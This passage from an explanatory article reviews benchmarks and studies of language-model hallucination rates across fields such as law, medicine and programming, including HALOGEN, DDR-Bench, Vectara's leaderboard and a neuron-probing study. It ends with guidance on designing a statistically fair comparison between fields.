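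The remaining factor is the amount of relevant training data. Fan and colleagues suggest that paper titles and function names appear all over the web, while the details of a paper or function often appear only in the full text. This would explain why models name real sources more reliably than they describe them. It may also explain part of the gap between fields, because many websites repeat the basic rules of evidence, but few repeat a particular guideline's recommendations.

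The programming results allow a cleaner test, because the task and the verifier stay the same while the language changes. GPT-5 without reasoning hallucinated in 28.7% of answers about Python, a very widely used language, compared with 62.0% for Elixir and 63.3% for Scala. Python had the lowest rate in 15 of the 17 configurations and tied for lowest in another. This comparison is still imperfect, because Python's registry holds many more packages than Elixir's, so a guessed Python name is more likely to match a real package.

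### Obscure and invented items

Fan and colleagues ran a separate experiment to test whether the field itself affects the hallucination rate. They wrote 350 short questions about art, geography, history, research and science. For art and research, half of the questions were about obscure real items and half were about invented ones, all written from the same templates. For example, one question was about the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by the artist Abir Karmakar, and another was about which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", an invented one.

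The researchers found no clear effect of field, but they did find a large difference between obscure and invented items. Models hallucinated more often about obscure items and declined to answer more often about invented ones. The researchers' explanation is that an invented title matches nothing in the training data, while an obscure one appears there just enough to make a guess worthwhile. This fits Kalai and colleagues' account of why models guess.

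The experiment is only weak evidence that fields don't matter. It has no questions on law, medicine or programming. Each group contains only 50 questions, so a single model's rate has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points, and the experiment could miss a moderate difference between fields. The questions on geography, history and science also mix obscure and invented facts. If one of these sets contained more invented items than another, models would hallucinate less on it regardless of its subject. The result does show that a comparison of fields can be wrong if it doesn't control for how obscure the questions are.

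### Nine tasks with different verifiers

The older benchmark HALOGEN, from January 2025, covers more kinds of work. Ravichander and colleagues gave 14 models 10,923 prompts in nine tasks, each with its own way of checking answers. The table shows average claim-level rates on five of the tasks for GPT-4 and two much smaller models:

| Task | Checked with | GPT-4 | Mistral 7B | RedPajama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
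| Importing software packages | Package registry | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Summarising news | Language model that compares claims with the article | 3% | 6% | 16% |
| Writing biographies | FActScore | 13% | 52% | 68% |
| Counting and listing items | Fixed lists | 63% | 75% | 86% |
| Answering yes or no, with reasons | Known answers | 86% | 79% | 39% |

The paper gives GPT-4's range as 4% to 86%, although its detailed results include the 3% for summaries. The 86% comes from questions that require little knowledge of a field, such as whether 7411 is a prime number or whether a series of flights connects two cities. The right answer is "yes" to every question about primes and "no" to all the others. Random guessing would give a rate of about 50%, but GPT-4 did worse. RedPajama did better, perhaps because the answer it tended to give happened to be right.

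Fan and colleagues would not count these failures as hallucinations, because their definition excludes reasoning errors. Without the two reasoning tasks, GPT-4's rates range from 3% to 13% on the tasks where a model is supposed to answer. Most of the published range therefore comes from how the researchers defined hallucination.

On the other three tasks, the right response is to decline. One asks for scientific references that support a false claim, such as that chloroquine cures coronavirus. To include such tasks, Ravichander and colleagues report three measures. The response ratio is the share of prompts that a model answers, and the hallucination score is the average share of unsupported claims in those answers. The utility score is the average of *u* over all prompts, where *f* is the share of unsupported claims in one answer:

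| | The model answers | The model declines |
|---|---|---|
| It should answer | *u = 1 − f* | *u = 0* |
| It should decline | *u = 0* | *u = 1* |

Alpaca 7B, a weak early model, invented 72% of the references it gave for false claims, compared with 33% for GPT-4. But Alpaca answered only 3% of those prompts, while GPT-4 answered 48%. Alpaca therefore ranked above GPT-4 on utility score (0.97 to 0.52), although it ranked below GPT-4 on hallucination score.

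Even when models were ranked by utility alone, their order changed from task to task. The rankings for summarising and simplifying text agreed closely, but the one for biographies only partly predicted the others. So a model that does well in one field may do badly in another, and a comparison of fields based on one model may not hold for another model.

The causes of errors varied too. Ravichander and colleagues call an error type A if the training data contained the correct fact, type B if it contained the false statement or a true one that misleads out of context, and type C if it contained neither. The package names found verbatim in training data were type B, and the errors about senators' education were often type A. When models described meetings between historical figures whose lives never overlapped, type B was rare because the two names seldom appeared in the same document. In a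 sample of hallucinations from summaries, 83% misreported the article and 17% added an outside fact. Better training data might help with package names but would do little to stop a model from misreporting an article it has been given.

### When the model already has the data

Hallucination rates can be much lower when the model works from supplied data, but the definition of hallucination may also change. In DDR-Bench, a test from *Hunt Instead of Wait* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a model explores a database without being asked a particular question and reports what it finds. The databases contain company accounts, hospital records, and readings from wearable devices. People checked 1,850 of the findings for statements that were correct but did not follow from anything the model had seen.

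Across the ten models listed, the average rate was 4.0% for company accounts, 2.6% for hospital records and 1.2% for wearable data. The paper reports that every model's rate is below 5%, but eight of its 30 individual results are higher, up to 9.09% for MiniMax-M2 on hospital records. If the researchers spread their sample evenly, each result is based on about 62 findings. One finding would then change a result by 1.6 points, and the differences between fields are at least as uncertain.

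These rates leave out false statements, such as when a model reported a downward trend as an upward one. The examples that did count as hallucinations came from background knowledge. Some models attributed a change in a company's finances to a real acquisition that the data did not mention. Others were given only part of a patient's medication list and filled in drugs that doctors commonly prescribe for the condition.

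The rate was lowest for the wearable data, possibly because the model had little to recall about it from training. If so, training data can both raise and lower the rate. A model that has learned more about a subject should make false claims about it less often, but it can also add more true facts that the supplied documents do not contain. A study of truth and a study of groundedness could therefore rank the same two fields in opposite order.

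Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, runs a public leaderboard of how often models hallucinate when summarising articles. In late 2025 it expanded the leaderboard from 1,000 articles to more than 7,700, in ten categories that include law, medicine and finance. Models must summarise each article using only the text provided. A detection model scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate covers only the articles that a model agrees to summarise.

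Hallucination rates were higher on the new articles than on the old ones, and higher on complex texts than on simple ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%, while the far more capable Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. Vectara also reports consistent differences between categories. But rates rose with article length, which alone could create a gap between fields.

The leaderboard counts summaries rather than individual claims, and its instructions allow a summary to be up to a fifth as long as the article. A longer article can therefore have a longer summary, with more claims that could be wrong. Long court opinions could produce a higher rate than short sports reports even if models were equally accurate per claim on both. To isolate the effect of field, Vectara would have to compare articles of similar length and complexity in each category.

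### Whether the same neurons are involved

Another approach is to examine a model's neurons, the many thousands of small computing units inside it. Earlier research had found that fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in one part of a model were enough to predict whether its answer would be wrong. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested whether the neurons that predict errors in one field also do so in another. They used five small models and six sets of 1,000 questions, on general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code.

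For each field, they trained a simple classifier to recognise wrong answers from the activity of the model's neurons, then tested it on all six fields. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The average was 0.783 on the field a classifier was trained on and 0.563 on the others. Some classifiers did worse than chance on other fields, so the activity they had learned to associate with errors was linked to correct answers there.

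Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different fields involve different neurons, but their fields also differ in the kind of task. The finance task is to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative about a company, and the code task is to judge whether a program has a security flaw. Few people would call a wrong answer on either task a hallucination. Law and science transferred best, at about 0.7 in both directions, which the researchers attribute to shared structured reasoning. Both sets are also multiple-choice, so the classifiers may have picked up something about the format. Format can't fully explain the result, since moral judgement and code both require a choice between two options and hardly transferred.

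Switching off the selected neurons changed the hallucination rate by about 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The neurons seem to signal errors rather than cause them. The study doesn't compare hallucination rates in law and science, and larger models may behave differently. But it gives another reason to test an error detector, like any other verifier, separately in each field.

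### A fair comparison

Before comparing fields, researchers have to decide whether they want to know if models are worse at medicine than at law when the facts are equally familiar, or if doctors see more hallucinations than lawyers do. The first comparison needs test questions that are equally obscure in each field. The second needs a random sample of what people in each field ask, with any difference in obscurity left in because it is part of what users experience. HalluHard's questions are neither matched for obscurity across fields nor randomly sampled from what people ask.

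The remaining conditions are the same for both:

| What can differ | How to deal with it |
|---|---|
| Model settings | Use the same models at the same level of reasoning. GPT-5.2's legal rate was 46.4% with no reasoning and 25.7% at the highest level |
| Type of claim | Give separate rates for rules, named sources and numbers, as well as the total |
| Unit and length | Count claims in every field, including programming, and draw the same number from each answer |
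| Abstention | Report how many questions the model declined in each field |
| Coverage | Measure it in each field with a list of claims known to be true |
| Verifier errors | Have experts label sound and hallucinated claims from each field and each model, then correct the rates |

Models should also answer each question three times, once from memory, once with web search, and once with the right document supplied. If a gap between two fields disappears with search, it probably comes from differences in what the models remember. If it disappears only when they receive the document, the problem is finding or accessing the source. A gap that remains even then must come from how the models read the text or how the verifier judges the answers.

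Such a study also has to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 30% and 35%, researchers need about 1,370 independent claims per field. But claims from one conversation tend to be right or wrong together. With *m* claims per conversation and a correlation of *ρ* between them, the required number grows by a factor of

*1 + (m − 1)ρ*

HalluHard draws up to 15 claims per conversation. If *ρ* is 0.2, the factor is 3.8, and each field needs about 5,200 claims from roughly 350 conversations. Fan and colleagues ran 100 conversations per field, so they could reliably detect only gaps of about nine percentage points or more. Claude's gap between law and the other two fields is far above that limit without web search, at about 40 points, but the gap of about four points with search is too small to detect reliably.
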